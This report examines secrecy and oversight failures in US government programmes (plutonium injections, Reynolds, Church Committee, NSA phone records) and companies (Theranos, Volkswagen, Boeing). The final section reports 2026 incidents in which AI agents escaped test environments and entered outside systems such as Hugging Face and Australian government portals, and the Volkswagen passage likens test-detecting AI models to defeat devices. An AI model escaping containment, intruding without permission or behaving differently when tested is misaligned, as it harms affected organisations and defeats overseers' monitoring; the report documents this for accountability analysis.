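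The experiments came to light slowly. The AEC held an internal inquiry in 1974, and in October 1986 the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power sent the Energy Secretary a staff report titled *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*. Little followed until November 1993, when the *Albuquerque Tribune* published a series on the plutonium patients. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, who had already begun a review of the department's secrets, acknowledged the experiments at a press conference on 7 December. President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee soon afterwards.

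In response, Clinton apologised on behalf of the government. According to the Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*, the government reached settlements with the 16 families of plutonium patients who had come forward, and agencies declassified about 7,000 documents for the inquiry. A presidential order of 1951 had already limited classification to national security, but officials reportedly cited bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the injections as late as the early 1970s. The people applying the rule were still those with something to hide. Clinton's 1997 directive on classified human research dealt with this more directly by calling for a member from outside government on each review board and for annual publication of the number of secret projects and their subjects.

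In the officials' defence, the Advisory Committee was persuaded that concern for national security and worker safety had motivated the research, and that the plutonium results still benefit nuclear workers. It could not determine whether the plutonium had physically harmed any particular patient. It also allowed that some officials may have equated bad publicity with a danger to national security, since a weapons programme needs public support. But that argument would justify hiding almost any misconduct in an important programme. Disclosure mainly led to legal claims and public anger, as the AEC had feared in 1947. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's view that the secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation.

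### United States v. Reynolds

On 6 October 1948, a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, during a test of secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Secretary of the Air Force objected that the aircraft had been on "a highly secret mission". The Judge Advocate General, the service's senior lawyer, swore that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security. The trial judge ordered the government to give him the report so he could decide whether it contained secrets. When the government refused, the judge treated negligence as proven and awarded damages.

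In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment six to three. It held that the head of a department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. A court then decides whether there is "a reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters. If there is, the judge should not insist on reading the document, even alone in chambers. The more a litigant needs the evidence, the harder the court should probe the claim, but no need can overcome the privilege once the court is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. The majority considered the widows' need weak because the Air Force had offered to let them question the three surviving crew members.

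The Court borrowed this compromise from the privilege against self-incrimination, where a witness who had to prove that an answer was dangerous would reveal what the privilege protects. The comparison is weak because a judge who reads a military report in private has not passed it to a foreign power. The Court also said that nothing suggested the electronic equipment had caused the crash, and concluded that the widows could prove their case without the report. But if the equipment was irrelevant, a judge could have released the pages about the engine and withheld the rest. Louis Fisher, a constitutional scholar who wrote a book on the case, argued that the Court could have read the report privately or let the widows' award stand.

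The secret report described poor maintenance, stating that the aircraft had been unsafe to fly because the Air Force had not carried out its own orders to modify the engines against fire. It also named the electronics squadron in charge of the project and said the mission needed a bomber able to fly at 20,000 feet or more, but it did not explain how the secret equipment worked. *Court will not revisit state secrets ruling based false record*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, relays the families' view that the crash had nothing to do with the secret project and was caused by errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew.

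The Air Force's investigators and lawyers could read all this while the case was in progress, but none of the judges who ruled on the case did. The widows settled for 75% of the original award. In early 2000, Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, learned on the internet that the government had declassified old Air Force accident reports, and she ordered the one about the crash.

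The families then asked the courts to reopen the settlement, arguing that the Air Force had lied to the judges. The Third Circuit rejected the claim in *Herring v. United States* (2005). The families had to prove that an officer of the court had intentionally committed a fraud directed at the court itself, and that the fraud had in fact deceived the court. Because the alleged fraud was perjury, they also had to show that the Air Force's statements could not reasonably be read as true. In claiming privilege, the Secretary had objected to disclosing the aircraft's mission or "information concerning its operation or performance". The families said that "its" referred to the secret equipment. The court thought "its" more naturally referred to the aircraft, which was how the widows' own lawyers had read it in the 1950s. On that reading, the privilege claim covered technical information about the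 B-29, including its engines.

The court in *Herring* said it had no need to decide whether the report contained military secrets, though the ruling is often read as finding that it did. The best defence of the Air Force in the ruling is that nobody could tell with any certainty, fifty years later, which seemingly insignificant details would have interested a Soviet spy. The B-29 was also still a front-line bomber in 1950. This is a good reason for a judge to be cautious about releasing a report, but not to leave it unread. There is no sign that disclosure did any military harm by 2000.

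The case itself led to little reform, and *Reynolds* remains the leading authority on the state secrets privilege. In 1974 Congress allowed judges to examine classified records privately in freedom of information cases. In 2009 the Justice Department adopted a policy against using the privilege to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and required the Attorney General's approval for each claim. The policy is useful, but the department can change it on its own.

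### The programmes that the Church Committee exposed

In December 1974 *The New York Times* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spied on Americans at home. A month later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. Three of the programmes it examined began with different security concerns. In SHAMROCK, the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors collected international telegrams for foreign intelligence. In MKUltra, the CIA studied drugs and other means of controlling behaviour, partly because it feared that communist states were ahead. COINTELPRO, run by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), was named after counterintelligence, the work of protecting an agency or country against hostile spies.

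COINTELPRO was short for "counterintelligence program", a misleading name for what the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) described as domestic covert action. Between 1956 and 1971, the FBI used forged letters, planted news stories and informers to break up political groups, including communists, the Ku Klux Klan, civil rights organisations and opponents of the Vietnam War. In 1964 it sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. The blog *time future contained in time past* (2013) reprints the committee's verdict that the FBI had run "a sophisticated vigilante operation" against freedom of speech and association. The committee wrote that many of the methods would have been intolerable even if every target had been violent.

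Under SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies gave the government copies of many international telegrams from August 1945 to May 1975, according to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*. In the program's last years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. In MKUltra, CIA officers gave LSD to people who did not know they were taking it. One of them, the army scientist Frank Olson, died in a fall from a New York hotel window in 1953, days after he was drugged.

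People with access to these secrets had many chances to object. The telegraph companies doubted that the arrangement was legal and sought assurances from the Secretary of Defense in 1947 and 1949, then continued for another quarter of a century. The FBI told attorneys general and some members of Congress about parts of its campaign against the Communist Party. In 1957 the CIA's own inspector general advised hiding the drug research from the American public as well as from enemies, because it involved "unethical and illicit activities". A 1963 inspection led the agency to suspend tests on unwitting people, but it led to no public account, and in 1973 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, had most of the MKUltra files destroyed. The committee blamed senior officials most, because they were responsible for controlling the agencies and had generally failed to make them obey the law.

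COINTELPRO was exposed after burglars took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and sent copies to newspapers. One document carried the programme's code name, and a television reporter, Carl Stern, sued for more records. An official investigation exposed SHAMROCK. Snider recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that he was a lawyer on the committee's staff when he and one colleague were assigned to investigate the NSA. A former deputy director of the agency eventually explained the programme to him.

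The executive branch resisted publication. On 7 October 1975 Attorney General Edward Levi asked Church, on the President's behalf, to postpone hearings on the NSA due to start the next day. The committee held them three weeks later, and on 6 November Church described SHAMROCK in public. A separate presidential inquiry, the Rockefeller Commission, had already found that some of the CIA's domestic activities were "plainly unlawful".

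Some of the secrecy was justified. A country that reads foreign messages has to hide which ones it can read and how, and the Church Committee did not dispute this. When it published documents from the NSA hearings, it removed passages that could reveal intelligence sources and methods, under criteria it had worked out with the White House and the agencies. Defenders of COINTELPRO can also point to the Klan's violence. The harm done by the investigations is harder to assess. After gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, in December 1975, some officials blamed the public disclosures about intelligence work. The committee had not named Welch, but a magazine hostile to the CIA had.

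Congress responded by making oversight permanent. The Senate created an intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did so in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required a judge's approval for most electronic surveillance conducted inside the United States to gather foreign intelligence. It also created a special court to review requests for that approval. The court meets in secret and normally hears only from the government.

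### The phone records programme

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The agency wanted to find unknown associates of terrorists by tracing who had called a suspect's number, and then who had called those callers. From May 2006 the surveillance court approved the collection, renewing its orders about every 90 days.

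The usual defence of secrecy was that terrorists who knew about the programme would avoid it. That was a fair reason to hide the numbers that analysts searched for and the companies that supplied the records. But the government also kept its interpretation of the law secret. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in 2001, let the FBI obtain records relevant to an authorised investigation. The government argued that almost everyone's phone records were relevant, because analysts needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered. Citizens could not have learned this by reading the statute. The court did not issue a full opinion explaining the interpretation until August 2013, after the programme had become public.

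Unlike the earlier programmes, this one was overseen by an outside court that could stop it. The court's main protection for the public was a rule that analysts could search the records only with phone numbers reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule. Each day the agency automatically compared new records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the standard.

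In an order of 2 March 2009, Judge Reggie Walton found that the government had repeatedly given the court inaccurate descriptions of the system, and that the safeguard had been violated so often that it had "never functioned effectively". The NSA explained that no single person there had a complete technical understanding of the system. Walton let the collection continue but required the court's permission for each search, except in emergencies, until the agency had corrected the problems. This restriction lasted about six months. It was a real sanction, but it came nearly three years late, and the public did not learn of it until 2013.

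Congress's intelligence committees also received briefings, and members of Congress could read a classified summary before they voted to renew the Patriot Act, although in 2011 the House committee did not pass the summary on to other representatives. That year, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the government had secretly interpreted the act in a way that would shock the public, but secrecy rules prevented them from describing the interpretation. At an open hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir", and added, "not wittingly". He later admitted that the answer was wrong.

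On 5 June 2013, *The Guardian* published a court order that required a Verizon company to hand over all its call records every day. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked it. *USA Today* had reported much of the story in 2006, but the government had never confirmed it. The order was marked for declassification in 2038.

Disclosure also let outsiders test whether the programme worked. Officials had credited NSA surveillance with helping to disrupt 54 terrorist plots or related events. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified evidence, reviewed the phone records programme in a January 2014 report. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The programme had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect in one case, a man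 who had sent money to a Somali militant group, but he was not planning an attack and the FBI might well have found him anyway. Three board members, a majority, also concluded that section 215 did not authorise the programme.

The two dissenting members disagreed about the law and thought their colleagues had undervalued the programme. They argued that it could show when a foreign plot had no American participants, and that a tool which has not yet stopped an attack may still stop one later. The point is reasonable, but the board had given the programme some credit for ruling out American links and still recommended ending it.

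In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that section 215 did not permit the collection. The USA Freedom Act, passed the next month, ended the practice. Phone companies kept the records, and the government had to request those linked to a specific search term. The act also required the surveillance court to appoint outside lawyers to argue in cases that raised new legal questions, unless it found this inappropriate. The government had to review the court's significant opinions for declassification and publish as much of each as it could, or at least a summary. This addressed the problem of secret law without exposing the targets of surveillance.

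Snowden's disclosures did real harm, though how much is disputed. He took many documents that weren't about phone records, including some that described surveillance of foreign targets that few Americans would object to. In 2016 the House intelligence committee concluded that he had done tremendous damage and that most of the documents had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Journalists who worked with the material challenged the report's accuracy, and most of the evidence of damage is still classified.

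### The cases against the five conditions

The table scores each case as it stood while the secret was being kept, before the later reforms. Each case became known because something had gone wrong, so the cases are not a fair sample of government secrecy.

| Case | Specific security reason | Existence known | Independent party saw the whole | Time limit or review | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
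| Plutonium injections | No; officials cited lawsuits and publicity | No | No | No | No |
| *Reynolds* | Partly; for the equipment, but hardly for the engine fire | Yes | No | No | The trial judge imposed one, but the Supreme Court reversed it |
| SHAMROCK, MKUltra and COINTELPRO | Partly; for interception methods, but not for harassment or drugging | No | Not until 1975 | No | Not until 1975 |
| Phone records | Partly; for targets and methods, but not for the legal interpretation | Partly; press reports that officials did not confirm | Partly; the court relied on the NSA's account | Partly; collection came up for renewal every 90 days, but secrecy could last until 2038 | Yes, but in secret |

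The phone records programme had significantly better oversight than the other cases, because a judge found violations and restricted the searches. The court failed where it depended on the NSA to describe its own system, because no opposing lawyer questioned the description and the judges had no technical staff of their own inside the agency to check it. In *Reynolds*, the widows knew that the report existed and the trial judge was willing to read it, but the Supreme Court would not make the government hand it over.

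Most of these secrets emerged through newspapers, a burglary, a daughter's search and a leak, which fits Sagar's view that democracies in practice depend on unauthorised disclosure. SHAMROCK is the main exception, and it suggests a less harmful route. The Church Committee could demand evidence, question officials and decide for itself to publish, so it could reveal the programme while withholding details that would have helped foreign governments. Snowden could not negotiate redactions with the agency before he acted. He gave the documents to journalists and left them to decide what was safe to print.

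## Company secrecy that hid danger

Companies usually cite trade secrets to justify withholding information, whereas government agencies usually cite national security. Trade secret law mainly protects a company against people who steal or leak valuable information, and it does not generally excuse the company from answering a regulator. Oversight therefore depends largely on whether a regulator asks for information, what it asks to see, and who examines it. Theranos, Volkswagen and Boeing each hid a danger from the public, and oversight failed for a different reason in each case.

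### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos in California in 2003. The company claimed that its portable analyser could run a full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. In 2013 it began selling tests to the public through the pharmacy chain Walgreens.

Walgreens had tried to check the technology first. In *Bad Blood* (2018), John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who investigated Theranos, recounts that the chain hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, in 2010. Theranos refused to show Hunter its laboratory. He also suggested testing the same patients at Theranos and Stanford Hospital to compare the results, but Holmes refused. Walgreens went ahead anyway, partly because its executives feared that a rival chain would sign a deal first. Outside scientists could not check the technology either. In early 2015 John Ioannidis,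 a Stanford professor, complained in the medical journal *JAMA* that Theranos had described its technology in the press but not in peer-reviewed research.

Regulators had not examined the analyser either. The Food and Drug Administration reviews devices that manufacturers sell to laboratories, but for years it had mostly not reviewed tests that a laboratory developed and ran itself. Oversight therefore fell to laboratory inspectors. According to Carreyrou, a state inspector who visited in late 2013 saw the room with ordinary commercial machines but not the room with Theranos's own devices.

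In 2014 Tyler Shultz, a young Theranos employee, complained to New York State officials about how the company handled the samples that regulators send laboratories to check their accuracy. He wrote that Theranos ran these samples on commercial machines while using its own devices for some patients. Shultz and a colleague, Erika Cheung, had both signed confidentiality agreements. When they spoke to Carreyrou in 2015, the company's lawyers threatened to sue them for revealing trade secrets, and Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence. Both refused to back down, but few junior employees could afford to do the same. Cheung wrote to the federal laboratory regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), in September 2015. The next month the *Journal* published Carreyrou's first article, which, according to Fortune (2018), exposed Theranos's use of competitors'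 machines for at least some of its tests.

CMS completed an inspection of the company's laboratory in Newark, California, that December. In January 2016 it told Theranos that problems in blood testing there put patients in "immediate jeopardy", meaning that serious injury or death was likely. CMS repeated this finding in its later sanctions letter. One problem involved a test of how quickly blood clots, which doctors use to set doses of blood-thinning drugs. Such findings are rare. Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* reports that 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories had deficiencies in this category. Walgreens stopped sending samples to Newark, according to BioPharma Dive, a trade publication. But when the broadcaster KQED asked CMS what its inspectors had found, a spokesperson replied that the agency could release the details only after it had approved the company's plan to correct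 the problems, so patients had to wait to learn which of their results to doubt.

In March 2016 CMS rejected Theranos's corrections. Dark Daily (2016), which covers the laboratory industry, reported that the agency was threatening to revoke the laboratory's licence and ban its owners from the business for two years. CMS imposed both sanctions that July. By then the company had voided two years of results from its own devices.

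In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investment law, brought a civil case alleging that Holmes, the company and its former president, Ramesh Balwani, had raised more than $700 million using misleading demonstrations and false statements (SEC, 2018). BioCentury's *SEC charges Theranos with fraud* reports the allegation that the analyser could complete "only a small number of tests". Holmes and Theranos settled without admitting or denying the claims. In 2022 a criminal jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients. Another jury convicted Balwani that year of defrauding investors and patients.

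Theranos had some genuine trade secrets, including its cartridge design, chemistry and software, which a competitor could have copied. But the comparison Hunter proposed would have revealed none of them, because it required only two sets of results for the same blood. The accuracy of a medical test is not a trade secret in any sense that matters to a patient, and neither is the make of machine that ran it. Theranos therefore failed the first of the five conditions, a specific reason for secrecy, on the facts that mattered most. It met the second only in part, because everyone knew it was hiding how its device worked, but hardly anyone knew it was hiding how seldom it used the device. No independent party saw everything it was hiding, and the company set no date for opening its methods to review. CMS could have imposed a consequence all along, but did so only after an employee and a journalist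 gave it reason to look.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen could not refuse inspection, because regulators must certify that a car meets the emissions limits before a company may sell it in the United States. In the standard test, a technician runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds, while instruments measure the exhaust. Publishing the schedule is fair to manufacturers and makes the results comparable, but it also lets every manufacturer know exactly what a test looks like.

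A car's computer can detect an emissions test from data it already receives on speed, steering, air pressure and how long the engine has been running. During the test, the wheels turn on rollers for about half an hour while the steering wheel hardly moves, and the speed rises and falls on a set schedule. Volkswagen's software used signals like these to recognise the test and then ran the emissions controls properly. On the road, it switched to a setting that released far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

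A team at West Virginia University exposed the gap without looking for fraud. European studies had already found that diesel cars exceeded the limits on the road by an average factor of four to seven. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars sold under the stricter American rules could be clean, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team. The council gave the team about $69,000 to test some of these cars (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

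*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on five Californian routes covering highways, city streets and mountain roads. The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre. The state regulator, the California Air Resources Board, also tested two of the cars on rollers in its laboratory.

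| Car | On the road, compared with the limit | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on mountain roads | Not tested |

The team also drove car B for nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but fell within it on flat stretches at a steady speed. The engines were already warm when the road tests began, which should have lowered emissions, because cold engines usually pollute more. Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers or allege cheating, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later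 identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. The California regulator tested repaired cars and still found high emissions. It and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then said they would not approve the next year's diesel models without a proper explanation. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted to the California regulator they had used a "defeat device". The company later said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

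The laboratory test had told regulators so little because a car that detected the test could pass as often as an honest one. If, for example, both pass 95% of the time, even ten passes in a row don't help an inspector tell them apart. Passing shows only that the car can meet the limit. To learn whether it usually does, an inspector needs access to the software or a test that the car cannot distinguish from ordinary driving. AI models that detect when they are being tested pose the same problem.

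Engine software is a genuine trade secret, since it takes years to tune and a rival could copy the settings, but the existence of a special test mode was not. US rules let manufacturers protect their software as long as they described to the regulator any feature that made the emissions controls less effective. Volkswagen left the test mode out of its applications. It had no legitimate reason to hide the mode. Regulators did not know that anything was missing, and they saw how the car behaved but not the instructions that made it behave that way. No date was set for reviewing the secret. Only the last of the five conditions held, because regulators could withhold approval. That power eventually led Volkswagen to confess, but by then it had been selling the cars in the United States for more than six years.

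### Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor showed that the aircraft was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

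The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner, but it delegates much of the checking. It authorises a manufacturer to appoint some of its own employees to decide on the agency's behalf whether designs meet FAA rules. The manufacturer still pays these employees. Two good arguments for this arrangement are that Boeing's engineers know a Boeing aircraft better than anyone else, and that the FAA would need many more staff to do the work itself.

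The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how delegation worked in this case. In 2013 one of the representatives agreed with a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor readings, the two problems that later contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not adequately change the design, and the representative did not tell the FAA. In a simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and found the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing did not share the test result and was not legally required to.

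The committee's Democratic staff wrote this account. Boeing and the FAA suggested that they had followed the certification rules. The committee did not deny this, but took the crashes as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

Boeing also withheld information from the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which itself decides how much training pilots need for a new model, so delegation does not explain everything that went wrong. Boeing wanted the group to require only a few hours on a computer or tablet, because sending every pilot to a flight simulator would make the aircraft less attractive to airlines. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), a settlement in which Boeing accepted a statement of facts, put the company's saving at $243.6 million.

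In June 2015 Boeing staff told the training group that MCAS could activate only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre. Boeing later extended it to nearly all flying speeds, including those around take-off and landing. The company told the FAA staff who assessed the aircraft's airworthiness, but not the training group, which had a separate chain of command. In November 2016 two of Boeing's technical pilots realised that the training group had outdated information. One wrote to the other, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing admitted that the two men then concealed the change and got the group to delete MCAS from its report. As a result, pilots' manuals and training materials in the United States did not mention the system.

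The flight before the Lion Air crash suggests how much that information could have helped. The same aircraft had the same fault, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what to do and told the crew to cut power to the system that was moving the tail, and they landed safely. Their captain did not record this step in the maintenance log, and the next day's crew did not know it. Better information would not have removed the danger, however, since the second crash happened even after Boeing and the FAA had sent pilots instructions. Critics have also pointed to poor maintenance at Lion Air.

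In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing promised to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, partly because they thought the misconduct was neither widespread nor the work of senior managers. In 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud, and no individual has been convicted for the deception the company admitted. Prosecutors found in 2024 that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. A judge rejected a plea deal that December. Under the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing admitted the facts again, accepted a total criminal penalty of $487.2 million and promised another $444.5 million to the victims' families. A court dismissed the charge in November 2025, and the families' last appeals to the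 Fifth Circuit failed in 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

Boeing could reasonably have kept MCAS's code and detailed engineering from Airbus, its main competitor. It could not reasonably keep secret that the system existed, when it could activate, or that it depended on one sensor, because pilots needed this information to fly the aircraft. Boeing withheld it from the training group to save money, so the first condition failed. The second failed for pilots, who did not know that anything was missing. Some FAA staff knew that MCAS could activate in a wider range of conditions, and others decided on training, but no independent party combined what they knew. There was no date for reviewing the secrecy. The FAA had the power to require simulator training or refuse approval, but the people who could use that power lacked the facts that would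 have justified it.

### Three ways in which inspection fails

Theranos avoided inspection of its device. Regulators inspected Volkswagen's cars, but software changed how the cars behaved during the test. Boeing did much of the inspection of its own aircraft. These failures overlap, since Theranos also gave regulators' samples special treatment and Boeing also misled the FAA's own staff. The distinction is still useful because a remedy for one failure may not fix another. A surprise visit to the laboratory would probably have exposed Theranos, but Volkswagen's cars would have passed surprise laboratory tests too. Testing the cars on the road solved that problem without anyone reading the software. Someone at Boeing had already spotted the danger, but no inspector had both the freedom and a reason to report it. AI developers that choose and pay their own auditors risk repeating Boeing's failure.

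Like the government cases, these are not a fair sample. They leave out the many firms that keep their methods secret and sell safe products, so they cannot show how often company secrecy hides danger. Car C in the West Virginia study, from another manufacturer, also ran on proprietary software, yet it met the limit on most roads. Delegated staff have also helped to certify many aircraft that fly safely, and without comparing those with the MAX, nobody can say how much delegation raises the risk of a crash. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out any company whose secret never came out. In these cases, patients could repeat a blood test elsewhere, researchers could measure exhaust on a public road, and investigators could recover flight recorders. A danger that left no such evidence outside the company would be much less likely to appear in a list like this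 one.

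## What AI developers disclosed about their incidents, and when

In 2026 several frontier developers admitted that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that carries out a long task on a computer without a person directing each step. These agents left traces on computers the developers did not own, so outsiders sometimes found an incident before the developer mentioned it. Their findings allow a rough comparison between when an incident happened and when the developer disclosed it.

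### The incidents

In the oldest case, a human hacker stole design details from OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. Executives told the staff and the board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. Cade Metz revealed the theft in *The New York Times* in July 2024. According to his sources, the executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

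The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026. Its investigators later recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its August 2026 technical report. It announced this the next day, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

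OpenAI's staff had noticed an earlier escape from the company's test environment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they cleaned up the affected system, but agents got out again two days later and nobody noticed. OpenAI described these events at a security conference in Las Vegas in early August. Reuters had just reported, in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2026), that OpenAI had found other past breakouts. One of Reuters's sources said those escapes were limited and that none of the agents were thought to have left OpenAI's network, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Finds More AI Agents Have Broken Confinement*.

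In September, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had traced activity by other agents to several more websites. Agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher between May and July. At Vanderbilt University, their requests left one user's access key in a log that anyone could read. OpenAI's agents had also been active on a German wiki, and the company discussed this activity publicly only after Reuters reported it. CTech noted that OpenAI did not immediately explain what it had known about that incident or why it had waited.

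In June OpenAI's models also reached non-public data on Australian government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified the Australian authorities in September.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, in incidents going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software published by one of the models had run on 15 systems. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that their incidents went further than they had first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. In August, Meta disclosed unauthorised access by its own AI, and in September Google confirmed events from May.

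Where an exact date is unclear, the table gives the latest possible one.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When affected parties knew | When the public knew | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from OpenAI's messaging system | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Staff in April 2023; OpenAI considered no customer or partner affected | July 2024 | A newspaper report |
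| OpenAI: escape that staff noticed | Before the Hugging Face attack | Before the Hugging Face attack | Unclear whether it affected any outsider | Early August 2026 | A conference talk, after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | 20 July | By 16 July, through Hugging Face's own detection | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | The victim's discovery |
| OpenAI: Australian government sites | June 2026 | By September | September | By 16 November | Reviews after the Hugging Face attack |
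| OpenAI: chemistry wiki | May–July 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | By 9 September | Independent researchers |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April 2026 | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic's own report, nine days after OpenAI's announcement |
| Meta | Unclear | By August 2026 | Unclear | August 2026 | Meta's own statement |
| Google | May 2026 | By September | Unclear | September 2026 | Google's confirmation |
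| OpenAI: escape during training | 20 September 2026 | Within minutes | Unclear | By 25 September | OpenAI's own report |

The delay between an incident and its disclosure ranges from a few days to more than a year. Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (Hindustan Times) that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. A company that discovers an incident late and reports it the next day has behaved differently from one that has known about it for months, even if the delays are equally long.

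### Security, ignorance or reputation

The agents that attacked Hugging Face used two flaws in the company's software, which was a good reason to withhold technical details until they were fixed. But Hugging Face announced the intrusion three days after the recorded activity ended. OpenAI announced its own role on 21 July and published a detailed account on 26 August. Both companies could therefore disclose the incident well before they explained how it happened.

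The security argument also does not justify withholding an incident from the organisation whose system the developer's agent entered. Only that organisation can repair the system, check what the agent read and warn the people concerned. Even if OpenAI had reason to keep details of the Australian portal incident from the public, the Australian government needed them as soon as the company had them.

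It is unclear when OpenAI had this information. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's press release about the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, lists intrusions into government health databases among the incidents that OpenAI and others identified after the Hugging Face attack. If those intrusions include the Australian case, the first weeks of the delay, and perhaps most of it, occurred because OpenAI did not yet know about the intrusion. Anthropic's timing is also consistent with the company searching its old records after a rival's announcement, but the dates alone do not show when anyone at Anthropic first noticed a breach.

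OpenAI probably delayed disclosing the Hugging Face attack because it didn't know its agents were responsible, since it spoke publicly one day after it says it identified them. According to California, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If so, the victim detected the attack before the company running the agents did. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Ezell and Bucknall warned that companies can avoid unwelcome evidence by not looking for it, and weak monitoring has the same effect even if nobody intends it.

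OpenAI knew about the earlier escape because its staff had found it and tried to repair the damage. They may have thought the repair had settled the matter. But the escape was more serious than the routine test-system faults that a company cannot be expected to report one by one, because the agent had reached the internet from an environment built to contain it. A short delay for security would have been reasonable, but no public explanation accounts for the rest of the delay.

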